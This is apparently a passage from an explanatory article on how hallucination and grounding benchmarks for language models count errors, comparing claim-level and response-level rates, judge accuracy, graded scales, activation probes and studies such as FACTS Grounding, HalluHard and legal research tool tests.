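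This changes how to interpret the 30.6 percent. A reader can see at once that an answer has no sources, but not that one sentence in a well-cited answer goes beyond the page it cites. The working pages that the model cited were usually relevant, and only 4 percent of them supported none of the statements in the response.

The type of question also affects how many responses are fully supported. For GPT-4 with search, close to 80 percent of responses to the Mayo Clinic questions had full support, compared with around 30 percent for the Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues note that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and draw on several kinds of source. Made-up links probably also reduce full support for the four models without search, because between 31 and 59 percent of the links they gave did not work, and one dead link can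 leave several statements unsupported.

The paper gives one example of a contradicted statement and one of an unsourced statement from GPT-4 with search, but no totals for either.

### How judge errors affect each rule

The any-failure rule is also the most sensitive to a judge's false alarms, because one is enough to fail a clean answer. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 26.6 percent of supported claims. If such errors were independent, a fully supported ten-claim answer would have a 95 percent chance of failing under the any-failure rule. With a threshold of one half, the chance would be only 3 percent, because the answer would need six false alarms to fail.

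SourceCheckup's judge seems to have been much more accurate. Doctors reviewed 110 statement-source pairs that the judge had rejected, all from GPT-4 with search, and confirmed that 105 of the statements had no support in any source provided. This implies that the judge wrongly flagged about 2 percent of supported statements. If such errors were independent, they would still fail about 12 percent of fully supported responses of average length. That could explain roughly 7 of the 45.7 percentage points in the observed failure rate, although unsupported statements that the judge accepted would offset part of this.

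The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the pooled rate for judge errors, but not the any-failure rate. To correct the any-failure rate, an evaluator would need to know how the errors are distributed across answers, because a judge that misreads a difficult source may make the same mistake on several claims. Evaluators can have people label complete answers, then compare the judge's pass or fail verdict on each answer with the human label.

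### OpenAI's two error rates for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a claim-level and a response-level rate for the same test. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The test therefore measures truth, as far as the grader can establish it, and not support. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these results:

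| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking's errors may be less concentrated than they look, because the two columns count different errors. The claim-level rate includes both minor and major errors, while the response-level rate includes only responses with at least one major error. Three minor errors in one response therefore count only toward the claim-level rate. The errors look extremely concentrated because only 4.8 percent of responses are counted as having one. Responses contained about 7.5 claims each, counting the incorrect ones, so independent errors at the claim-level rate of 4.5 percent would affect about 29 percent of responses.

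This difference appears to be large. A claim-level rate of 4.5 percent means about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. If all of them were major, the five or so responses that failed would have to contain about seven each, and nearly every claim in those responses would be wrong. Most of the errors were probably minor. Either the share of responses with any error or the share of claims with a major error would allow a like-for-like comparison, but the chart shows neither.

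The size of the improvement also depends on the rate used. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65 percent lower rate of incorrect claims and 78 percent fewer responses with a major error. It also made slightly fewer claims per response, so the number of incorrect claims per response fell by about 70 percent. The remaining gap between 70 and 78 percent must come from a smaller share of errors being major, more clustering of major errors in the same responses, or both.

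OpenAI checked the grader by having people independently assess claims it had extracted, and their verdicts matched the grader's on 75 percent of them. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the disagreements covered a quarter of the claims, more than five times the share that the grader marked incorrect for gpt-5-thinking. If people were right in even a fifth of these cases, and the checked claims were typical, the grader would have made as many mistakes as it reported errors. The effect on the response-level rate is harder to estimate because the 75 percent figure measures agreement on whether claims were factual, not on whether errors were major.

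OpenAI also tested the thinking models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, and followed those benchmarks in reporting only claim-level rates. Another chart from the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that gpt-5-thinking's rate with browsing was 1 percent or less on each set of prompts. Its claims were therefore at least four times as likely to be incorrect on the ChatGPT prompts, though the grading also differed. In the benchmark tests, o3 marked each claim true, false or unsure. Many claims without evidence would be marked unsure, but the card's description of the method does not explain how those claims count toward the error rate.

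### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with a major one. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, instead reports that responses "with errors" were 30 percent less common than for GPT-5.1. According to a note, claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. This follows from the formula when both rates count the same errors, but gpt-5-thinking's two published rates counted different errors.

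OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, likewise counts errors by claim and by response. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18 percent less likely to contain any error. The improvement could be smaller for responses even if errors did not become more spread out. If errors were independent and each answer had ten claims, cutting the claim-level error rate by a third, from 15 to 10 percent, would reduce the share of answers with any error from 80 to 65 percent, a drop of 19 percent. OpenAI gives only the relative changes, which aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.4's errors cluster.

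The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two measures, neither of which is a claim-level rate. The first is the share of responses with any factual error, and the second is how often the model repeats the specific error that a user had flagged in an earlier model's response. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

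The prompts come from conversations that users had flagged, and OpenAI warns that they produce much higher error rates than ordinary use. Astra's response-level rate therefore can't be compared with the 4.8 percent for gpt-5-thinking, which came from representative prompts and counted only major errors. The any-error rate also doesn't distinguish a response with one error from a response with ten. Unlike the measures in the older cards, the repeat measure tests for a known mistake instead of relying on the grader to find one, but it covers only one error per conversation.

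Another figure for Astra, 4.2 percent, is not an update of gpt-5-thinking's 4.5 percent, though it is easy to mistake for one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, describes it as a hallucination rate and reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave 4.2 percent, then 2 percent, then 4.2 percent again. The researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card offered "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure among its alignment results, next to 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure seems to come from a test, described separately on the page, in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. If so, it measures false statements about what the model can do and is weak evidence of how often Astra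 gets facts wrong in a long answer.

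## Judging the whole answer at once

An evaluator can give a judge the whole answer and its sources and ask for a single verdict, instead of scoring claims one by one. This takes fewer model calls and lets the judge consider how the sentences fit together. In the MontageLie tests, for example, GPT-4o-mini caught misleading orderings more often when it read the whole text than when it judged separate facts. But a judge giving one verdict on a long answer can easily miss a single unsupported detail, and the verdict doesn't show how much of the answer is unsupported.

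### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that gives each answer one verdict. It has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each prompt contains a document from the web, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), with a maximum of 32,000, or roughly 24,000 English words. One request asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for current window cleaners.

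Human raters wrote the requests for documents in fields such as finance, medicine and law. They avoided tasks that needed creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics, so a failure should usually mean that the model departed from the document, not that the task was too hard. The original version scored a model in four steps:

1. The model answers every prompt.
2. Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each decide whether the answer is grounded. It passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. Greetings and opinions need none.
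3. The judges also fail answers that evade the request.
4. Each judge's score is the share of answers that pass, and the model's final score is the average of the three.

Models rated their own answers about 3 percent higher on average than other models' answers. Using several judges reduces the effect of this favouritism.

### Overall verdicts and span-by-span checks

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven judge prompts on 402 responses that people had labelled as grounded or ungrounded. One prompt asked the judge to reason step by step and then give an overall verdict. Another showed the judge the document and the full response but asked about one short span of text at a time.

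In each cell below, the first figure is the share of ungrounded responses that the judge passed, and the second is the share of grounded responses that it failed. The last column shows the prompt the benchmark adopted for each judge.

| Judge | One overall verdict | Span by span | Adopted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% / 6.7% | 21.0% / 22.4% | 45.2% / 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% / 4.1% | 79.0% / 10.2% | 56.5% / 5.2% |
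| GPT-4o | 93.5% / 1.2% | 64.5% / 10.2% | 32.3% / 17.2% |

All three judges date from 2024 and have long had successors, so these figures are out of date, but they still show a trade-off. The percentages imply that about 62 of the responses were ungrounded and the rest, about 344, were grounded. Checking span by span requires many small decisions, which give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. With Claude, this method caught 32 more of the ungrounded responses than the overall verdict did, but it also wrongly failed 54 more of the grounded ones.

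GPT-4o's overall verdicts were right 84.7 percent of the time, although it passed nearly every ungrounded response. A judge that passed everything would have been just as accurate, because about 85 percent of the responses were grounded. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose each judge's prompt by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. An F1 score combines how many of a class's members a judge finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the grounded and ungrounded classes, so the smaller class counts equally.

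FACTS Grounding publishes one verdict per answer, but its original judges reached that verdict sentence by sentence. The benchmark did not adopt the overall-verdict prompt for any of them. Claude had to label each sentence before giving a final answer, while Gemini and GPT-4o had to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support.

The choice of prompt also changes the score a model receives. Claude would mark 90 percent of the labelled responses as grounded with the overall prompt and 69 percent with the span-by-span prompt, when the true figure was about 85 percent. With the adopted prompts, Gemini would mark 89 percent as grounded, Claude 82 and GPT-4o 75. On the leaderboard, Gemini also gave all nine models their highest scores and GPT-4o gave them their lowest, even when GPT-4o was judging its own answers.

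### Version 2 and its leaderboard

Google DeepMind launched the second version on 9 December 2025 (*FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025). Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and hosts the leaderboard. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the original prompts and pass rule but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly revised the judging instructions.

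They tested the new judges on 320 labelled responses. This test compared the original and revised instructions, so it doesn't repeat the earlier comparison between overall and span-by-span verdicts. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge and instructions | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Grounded responses failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 49 | 18 |
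| GPT-5, revised | 22 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised | 35 | 42 |

With the original instructions, GPT-5 passed 72 percent of the ungrounded responses, so switching to a newer model was not enough to solve the problem. The revised instructions cut that share to 32 percent, but GPT-5 then failed 27 percent of the grounded responses. Both judges were less accurate with the revised instructions than a judge that passed every response, although their macro-F1 was higher.

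In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding leaderboard with 74.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0) were too close to rank because each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1 percent, o3 36.2 and o4-mini 29.3. Developers have since released stronger models.

These scores are hard to read as shares of grounded answers. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard as in the test, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only 78 percent, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score 42. But o3 and o4-mini scored below 42. The penalty for evasive answers probably doesn't explain this, since it lowered scores by only 1 to 5 percent in the first version. So the judges' error rates probably vary between models, possibly because an answer with many unsupported claims is easier to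 catch than an answer with one.

### Why one slip and a baseless answer get the same mark

FACTS Grounding applies the any-failure rule, so both George Harrison answers fail. Answer A has one wrong date, and Answer B has eight claims without evidence, any one of which would be enough to fail it.

A model that scores 70 percent could therefore be adding one stray detail to 30 percent of its answers, or ignoring the document completely in 30 percent of them. The difference matters to a developer because the two problems probably need different fixes.

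The four-label prompt already collects much of the missing information. In its worked example, the judge's only context is that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, the claim that bananas cost less than apples is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

Applied correctly to the Harrison answers, which have five sentences each, the prompt would give these labels:

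| Answer | Supported | Contradictory | Unsupported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | Fail |

Answer B's opening sentence counts as unsupported because the prompt requires support for the full sentence and the source confirms only part of it. Publishing the label counts with the verdict would distinguish the two answers without more model calls.

### A five-level scale

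A graded scale keeps the convenience of a single rating but allows for more than two outcomes. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, use one to assess an AI agent on workplace tasks. In one scenario, the agent has to find an employee's record, check her leave balance, create a programming test and schedule it. The source set is the output of the tools that the agent used along the way. A judge lists the claims that the tool outputs support and those they don't, then chooses a level:

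| Level | Label | Description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ungrounded | Mostly fabricated, with no meaningful connection to the tool outputs |
| 2 | Poorly grounded | Some claims connect to the outputs, but most are unsupported |
| 3 | Partially grounded | Key claims have support, but there are notable unsupported ones |
| 4 | Mostly grounded | Most claims are traceable to the outputs, with some acceptable inferences |
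| 5 | Fully grounded | The outputs directly support every factual claim |

If the Wikipedia paragraph replaced the tool outputs, Answer B would be at level 2, because the paragraph supports only two of the answer's ten claims. Answer A would probably be at level 4, though a strict judge might choose level 3 on the grounds that a wrong release date is not an "acceptable inference".

The scale therefore separates the two Harrison answers, but it measures only how much of an answer is unsupported, not in what way. An answer with eight contradicted claims and two supported ones would also be at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 also overlap, since one refers to the importance of the supported claims and the other to their number. An answer could fit both descriptions if its key claims and most of its claims overall were supported but a notable one was not.

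The agent, which used the model Kimi K2.5, averaged 3.7 out of 5 on almost 5,000 scenarios. Like a pass rate, an average can hide large differences between answers. The average would be about 3.7 if two thirds of the answers were at level 5 and the rest at level 1, or if 70 percent were at level 4 and the rest at level 3. Somerstep and colleagues also chart how many answers received each rating, which is more informative.

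For answers rated below 3, they also recorded whether the agent had made a claim with no basis in any output, misread an output, or made a claim without retrieving or citing available evidence. These categories partly separate missing evidence from misreadings, some of which contradict the source. However, they did not categorize errors in answers rated 3 or higher, which would include most answers with a single false claim.

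The tools in this test were simulated, and Kimi K2.5 made up their outputs. A rating of 5 therefore shows that the agent reported the outputs faithfully, even though the employee and her leave balance did not exist.

### How consistently judges apply the levels

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten models' ratings with human ratings of answers based on retrieved documents. Each answer was rated severely ungrounded, moderately ungrounded or fully grounded. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge and the people rank the answers identically and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.63, so its ranking was clearly related to the human one but far from identical.

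The judges were better at telling fully grounded answers from severely ungrounded ones than from moderately ungrounded ones. They also did worse on longer answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of moderately ungrounded answers among the long ones, so length itself may not be the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash had particular trouble with long answers and often gave ungrounded ones the top rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this much less often.

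A graded judge is probably most reliable for answers with almost no support and least reliable for mostly sound answers with a few unsupported claims. A five-level scale may be harder to apply than a three-level one because the judge must distinguish between more levels in the middle.

Combining judges helped somewhat, though a simple average of all ten judges' ratings scored 0.58, worse than the best judge alone. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model for each judge to predict, from features such as an answer's length and topic, when its rating would be close to the human one. For each answer, they averaged the ratings of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. This raised the score to 0.68.

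Kendall's tau measures only how well a judge orders the answers. A judge that rated every answer one level too low could still get a high tau, even though its average rating would be wrong. Tau also doesn't show whether a judge would give the same answer the same level twice.

### Detectors trained on RAGTruth

Evaluators can also train a smaller model to estimate the probability that an answer is ungrounded. This requires many labelled examples, and a common source is RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses published in 2024. Six language models from 2023 used supplied material to answer questions, summarize text and describe structured data, and people marked the exact words that the material did not support.

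*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compares several detectors on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. A response counts as ungrounded if it contains even one unsupported span, and 34.9 percent of the responses did. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random ungrounded response a higher score than a random grounded one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. F1 here measures how well a detector identifies ungrounded responses when it flags every response it scores above 0.5.

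| Detector | How it reaches a score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Judges whether the source supports the response | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Scores each token, then takes the highest score | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | Reads the model's internal activations | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect-large and the probe | Takes a weighted average of the two scores | 0.924 | 0.820 |

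LettuceDetect had a head start over MiniCheck because its developers trained it on RAGTruth. The probe's training data also came from RAGTruth.

### Reading another model's activations

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of the network. Earlier detectors used the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They therefore could not check answers from closed models such as GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't see. Rathmayr and colleagues instead give the finished answer to a separate open model, the observer. It works as follows:

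1. The observer processes the source material, the question and the answer once, without writing anything.
2. The method takes the activations from a layer near the middle of the network and averages them over the tokens of the answer. With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, this gives 5,120 numbers.
3. It standardizes these numbers and reduces them to 512, written **x** below.
4. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns **x** into a probability:

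> P(ungrounded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*))

Training on 15,090 labelled responses sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. With the largest observer and no reduction to 512 numbers, the classifier almost memorized the training data but scored only 0.801 on the test responses. Stronger regularization, another way to prevent memorizing, worked slightly better than the reduction.

The activations contained more usable information than the observers' own verdicts. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the four observers directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, the AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. But the researchers used only one prompt and didn't tune it for any of the models, so better prompts might narrow the gap. The probes took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response, which is fast enough to check an answer before a user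 sees it.

The combined figures in the table somewhat overstate the detectors' performance. The six models' failure rates ranged from 9.3 percent for GPT-4 to 55.8 percent for Mistral 7B, so a detector improves its combined figure somewhat just by giving higher scores to the weaker models' answers. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated the probe's AUROC separately for each model, it averaged 0.857, compared with 0.894 for the combined data, and was 0.811 for GPT-4.

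The 0.5 threshold also works badly when failures are rare. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10 percent of which were ungrounded. Current models may have low failure rates too, so anyone using the probe on them would need to choose a new threshold from labelled examples.

Performance also varied by dataset and task. On HaluEval, another dataset, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed the results by about 0.02 at most. The kind of text therefore seems to matter more than which model wrote it, at least among these six.

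### What a single probability hides

A probability of 0.9 means the detector is 90 percent confident that something in the answer lacks support, not that 90 percent of the answer does. Answers A and B would both count as ungrounded in the training data, so a perfect detector would give both a probability close to 1. An imperfect one might even give Answer A a higher probability, if its wrong date is easier to recognise than Answer B's plausible additions.

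How each detector combines its evidence may also affect which failures it catches. The probe averages activations over the whole answer, so a single wrong date in a long response may barely change the result. LettuceDetect uses the highest score of any token, so one suspicious word is enough to flag the answer, but further unsupported words add nothing. This difference might partly explain why the two work better together. Evaluators could test this by using RAGTruth's marked spans to group ungrounded responses by how much of each is unsupported, then comparing the detectors on each group.

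LettuceDetect's token scores could also provide some of the information that the single probability leaves out. If the detector worked well on both answers, it would flag a small share of the tokens in Answer A and a large share in Answer B. That share still would not show whether the source contradicts the flagged words or just doesn't mention them.

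## Reporting false claims and missing support as separate numbers

An evaluator needs two verdicts to find out how much of an answer lacks support and whether any of it is false. Several evaluations since 2024 have collected both, some for whole answers and others for single claims, but most merge the two failures in their labels or published totals.

### Correctness and groundedness in legal research tools

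A lawyer needs a correct answer and an authority to cite for it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools for both, with GPT-4 without search as a comparison. They wrote or adapted 162 of the 202 questions and took the other 40 unchanged from existing question sets. They registered the questions before the test so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. The questions ranged from bar exam problems to simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise.

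People with legal training scored each response by hand. They first labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and any false information made it incorrect. They then labelled only the correct responses for groundedness. The study illustrates these labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. All three responses below correctly say that it does.

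| Label | Authority cited |
|---|---|
| Grounded | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that recognised the right |
| Misgrounded | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning |
| Ungrounded | None |

Magesh and colleagues then combined the labels into three totals. Accurate responses are correct and grounded, hallucinated responses are incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete responses are refusals or ungrounded. They treated a wrong citation as worse than a missing one because a wrong citation misrepresents the source.

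| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. Westlaw's responses were also the longest, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so there were more places for a mistake to occur. A fourth person relabelled 48 responses without seeing the original labels and chose the same final category for 85 percent of them.

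The totals don't show how often the tools gave false answers. Westlaw's 33 percent includes both false answers and correct answers with a bad citation. A lawyer could still use a correct answer after finding a better authority, but would have to discard a false one. The "incomplete" category similarly combines refusals with other incomplete responses. If every incomplete response from Ask Practical Law AI was a refusal, 45 percent of its answers were hallucinated; if none was, the figure is 17 percent. Magesh and colleagues also compared the tools on direct answers alone, and found that neither Ask Practical Law AI nor Westlaw was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

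Incorrect responses have no groundedness label, so the results also don't show what kind of support the false answers had. In the published examples, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from an older case as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about collateral on fraudulent loans when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It also described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Both Westlaw responses count as hallucinated, even though only the first cites a case that contradicts it.

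Missing citations and false claims can also have the same cause. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and omits citations to cases that its database flags as bad law. If so, a reader who considers missing citations less serious than false claims could overlook the sentences most likely to be false.

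"Grounded" has a narrower meaning here than in most of the computer science literature. If a tool accurately reports a decision from the wrong jurisdiction, the response is misgrounded, because the decision doesn't govern the question. This definition suits lawyers, but it makes the label measure both the quality of the search and how faithfully the tool used what it found.

### HalluHard's two verdicts on each citation

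LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. In one response, Lexis+ AI cited a real case as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The HalluHard benchmark first checks whether a cited source exists, then whether it supports the claim, and scores the two separately.

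HalluHard has 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford-led study of legal tools. Half of the research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources inline for factual claims.

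For the legal, research and medical questions, a judge extracts the claims that have a citation and gives two verdicts on each:

- **Reference:** the cited source exists, and every detail in the citation matches it.
- **Content:** the source fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if either verdict is negative. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of these three domains and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 per domain. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

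Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate across the four domains, at 30.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.2-thinking with web search at 38.2 percent. Without search, their rates were 60.0 and 53.8 percent. These averages combine claim-level rates from three domains with a response-level rate from coding, so they are neither a share of claims nor a share of responses. The figures are from February 2026, and both developers have since released stronger models.

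Fan and colleagues publish separate reference and content failure rates for research questions. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate. Because a claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, the difference is the share of claims that failed only on content.

| Model | Hallucinated overall | Reference failed | Content failed | Only content failed |
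|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search almost eliminated bad references for both models. But of all the claims GPT-5.2-thinking made, the share with a sound reference that didn't support the claim barely changed, from 47.2 to 46.2 percent. This is partly because search gave the model many more sound references. Among only the claims with a sound reference, the share that the reference didn't support fell from about 66 to 49 percent for GPT-5.2-thinking and from about 74 to 24 percent for Opus 4.5.

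Opus may have done better on the content check because it cited easier sources, not because it read them more carefully. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so GPT may often have relied on an abstract or a snippet. A model that cites easier sources will do better on this check, even if a researcher would rather have the paper.

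Search didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions, where its hallucination rate was 33.5 percent without search and 35.6 percent with it. In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns, and models sometimes repeated their own mistakes. In the research conversations, 4 to 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, depending on the model.

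### What a failed content check can mean

The content verdict comes closer to measuring missing support than a single hallucination rate does, but it still combines several failures. The instructions for legal questions tell the judge to answer "No" whether the source contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or supports only part of it. Fan and colleagues say the instructions for research and medicine are similar.

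Two of their examples show how different these failures can be. In one answer, a model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the SimpleQA paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. In another, a model credited Carol Dweck's 2006 book on mindset with sample questions that physics teachers could ask a struggling student. The book recommends the general approach but doesn't contain the questions. The judge failed both claims, although the people who labelled the Dweck claim accepted it as a fair application of the book's ideas.

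The content rate also includes some failures caused only by bad references. Under the legal instructions, a claim with a bad reference automatically fails on content too, and the reference check is strict. The judge rejected a citation of one physics education article because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. If the same rule applied there, the claim would have failed on content even if the article fully supported it. The overall and content rates in the table are close, which suggests that the rule had much the same effect on research questions. This is a good reason to prefer the last column.

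Unlike the legal study, HalluHard also does not penalize missing citations. Its judge skips claims without a citation, even though the model was told to provide one. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and cites sources for five of them, four of which pass. Its hallucination rate is 20 percent, but it would be 80 percent if the 15 uncited claims counted as failures. The legal study would label the same answer ungrounded if its key claims were among those 15 and it contained nothing false. A model could lower its HalluHard score by citing sources only for its high-confidence claims, which may be good behaviour or may hide a largely unsupported answer.

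Both problems look fixable without a new benchmark. The judge writes a short explanation with every verdict, so evaluators could sort the content failures into contradictions, claims the source doesn't address, and claims it only partly supports. They could also count the uncited claims and publish that number next to the rate.

### Similar claim support but different contradiction rates

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give contradictions their own label in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, a study of memory systems, which store an AI agent's past conversations so that it can look things up later. They propose a system called QEMem and compare it with existing ones on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten very long conversations. For a sample of 240 questions, they checked the full outputs of four systems, including the reasoning before the final answer. All four used Claude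 Opus 4.5 to write the answers.

The source set for every system was the original conversations. A judge, also Opus 4.5, labelled each claim supported, unsupported, contradicted or unverifiable, without knowing which system had produced it. If a claim seemed to lack evidence, the conversation was searched again before the claim was labelled. The percentages below are weighted to represent the whole benchmark.

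| System | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Answers with a contradiction | Fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 2.38 | 2.4% | 82.3% |
| MemR³ | 92.5% | 5.75 | 17.7% | 66.4% |
| NEMORI | 91.2% | 4.90 | 14.3% | 62.2% |
| QEMem | 89.6% | 2.73 | 4.6% | 77.7% |

The four systems are within four percentage points of one another on claim support, but MemR³ contradicted the conversation in about seven times as many answers as SimpleMem. QEMem had the lowest claim support but roughly a quarter of MemR³'s contradiction rate. Someone who saw only the claim support scores would probably choose MemR³ over QEMem, which would be the worse choice if they were worried about false statements.

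Some of this difference arises because MemR³ made more than twice as many claims per answer as SimpleMem or QEMem. Li and colleagues found that the extra explanations in the longer outputs often contained wrong dates or attributed something to the wrong person. When they counted only the claims that made up the final answer, the systems' groundedness scores ranged from 75.8 to 82.3 percent, with no statistically significant differences.

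But length doesn't seem to explain everything. The study does not give contradiction rates by claim, but every answer with a contradiction has at least one contradicted claim, so dividing the contradiction rate by the number of claims per answer gives a minimum rate. This is 3.1 per 100 claims for MemR³, 2.9 for NEMORI, 1.7 for QEMem and 1.0 for SimpleMem. If the published support rates pool all the claims, at least four in ten of MemR³'s failed claims were contradictions, compared with a minimum of about one in six for QEMem. The true figures could be higher, since some answers may contain several contradictions.

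Changing the order of the evidence altered the judge's classification of 5 out of 40 answers, and a manual check of 29 disputed cases found nine wrong verdicts. Such errors could easily account for the gap between SimpleMem and QEMem, but probably not for the gap between either of them and MemR³. The outputs are also short by the standards of long-form evaluation, so the result shows that the two rates can diverge, but not how far they usually do in a long report.

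### Penalties for invented details in shopping advice

Another option is to keep one score but penalise unsupported content more than missing content. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) does this for everyday requests. The company Mercor built it from 400 hidden tasks in shopping, food, gaming and home repairs, and tested ten models on it with web search in November 2025. In one public example, someone in Halifax, Canada, wants two laptops that can run a particular game and cost no more than 800 dollars.

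For each task, experts wrote a list of criteria, such as the price limit or the amount of storage, and marked the most important as hurdles. A response that misses a hurdle scores zero for the task. For the rest, a judge first decides whether the response appears to meet each criterion. For many of the criteria in gaming and shopping, the judge then checks the response's claims against the web pages the model used. A criterion scores +1 if the response meets it and the pages support the relevant claim, 0 if the response doesn't meet it, and −1 if the response appears to meet it but the pages don't support the claim.

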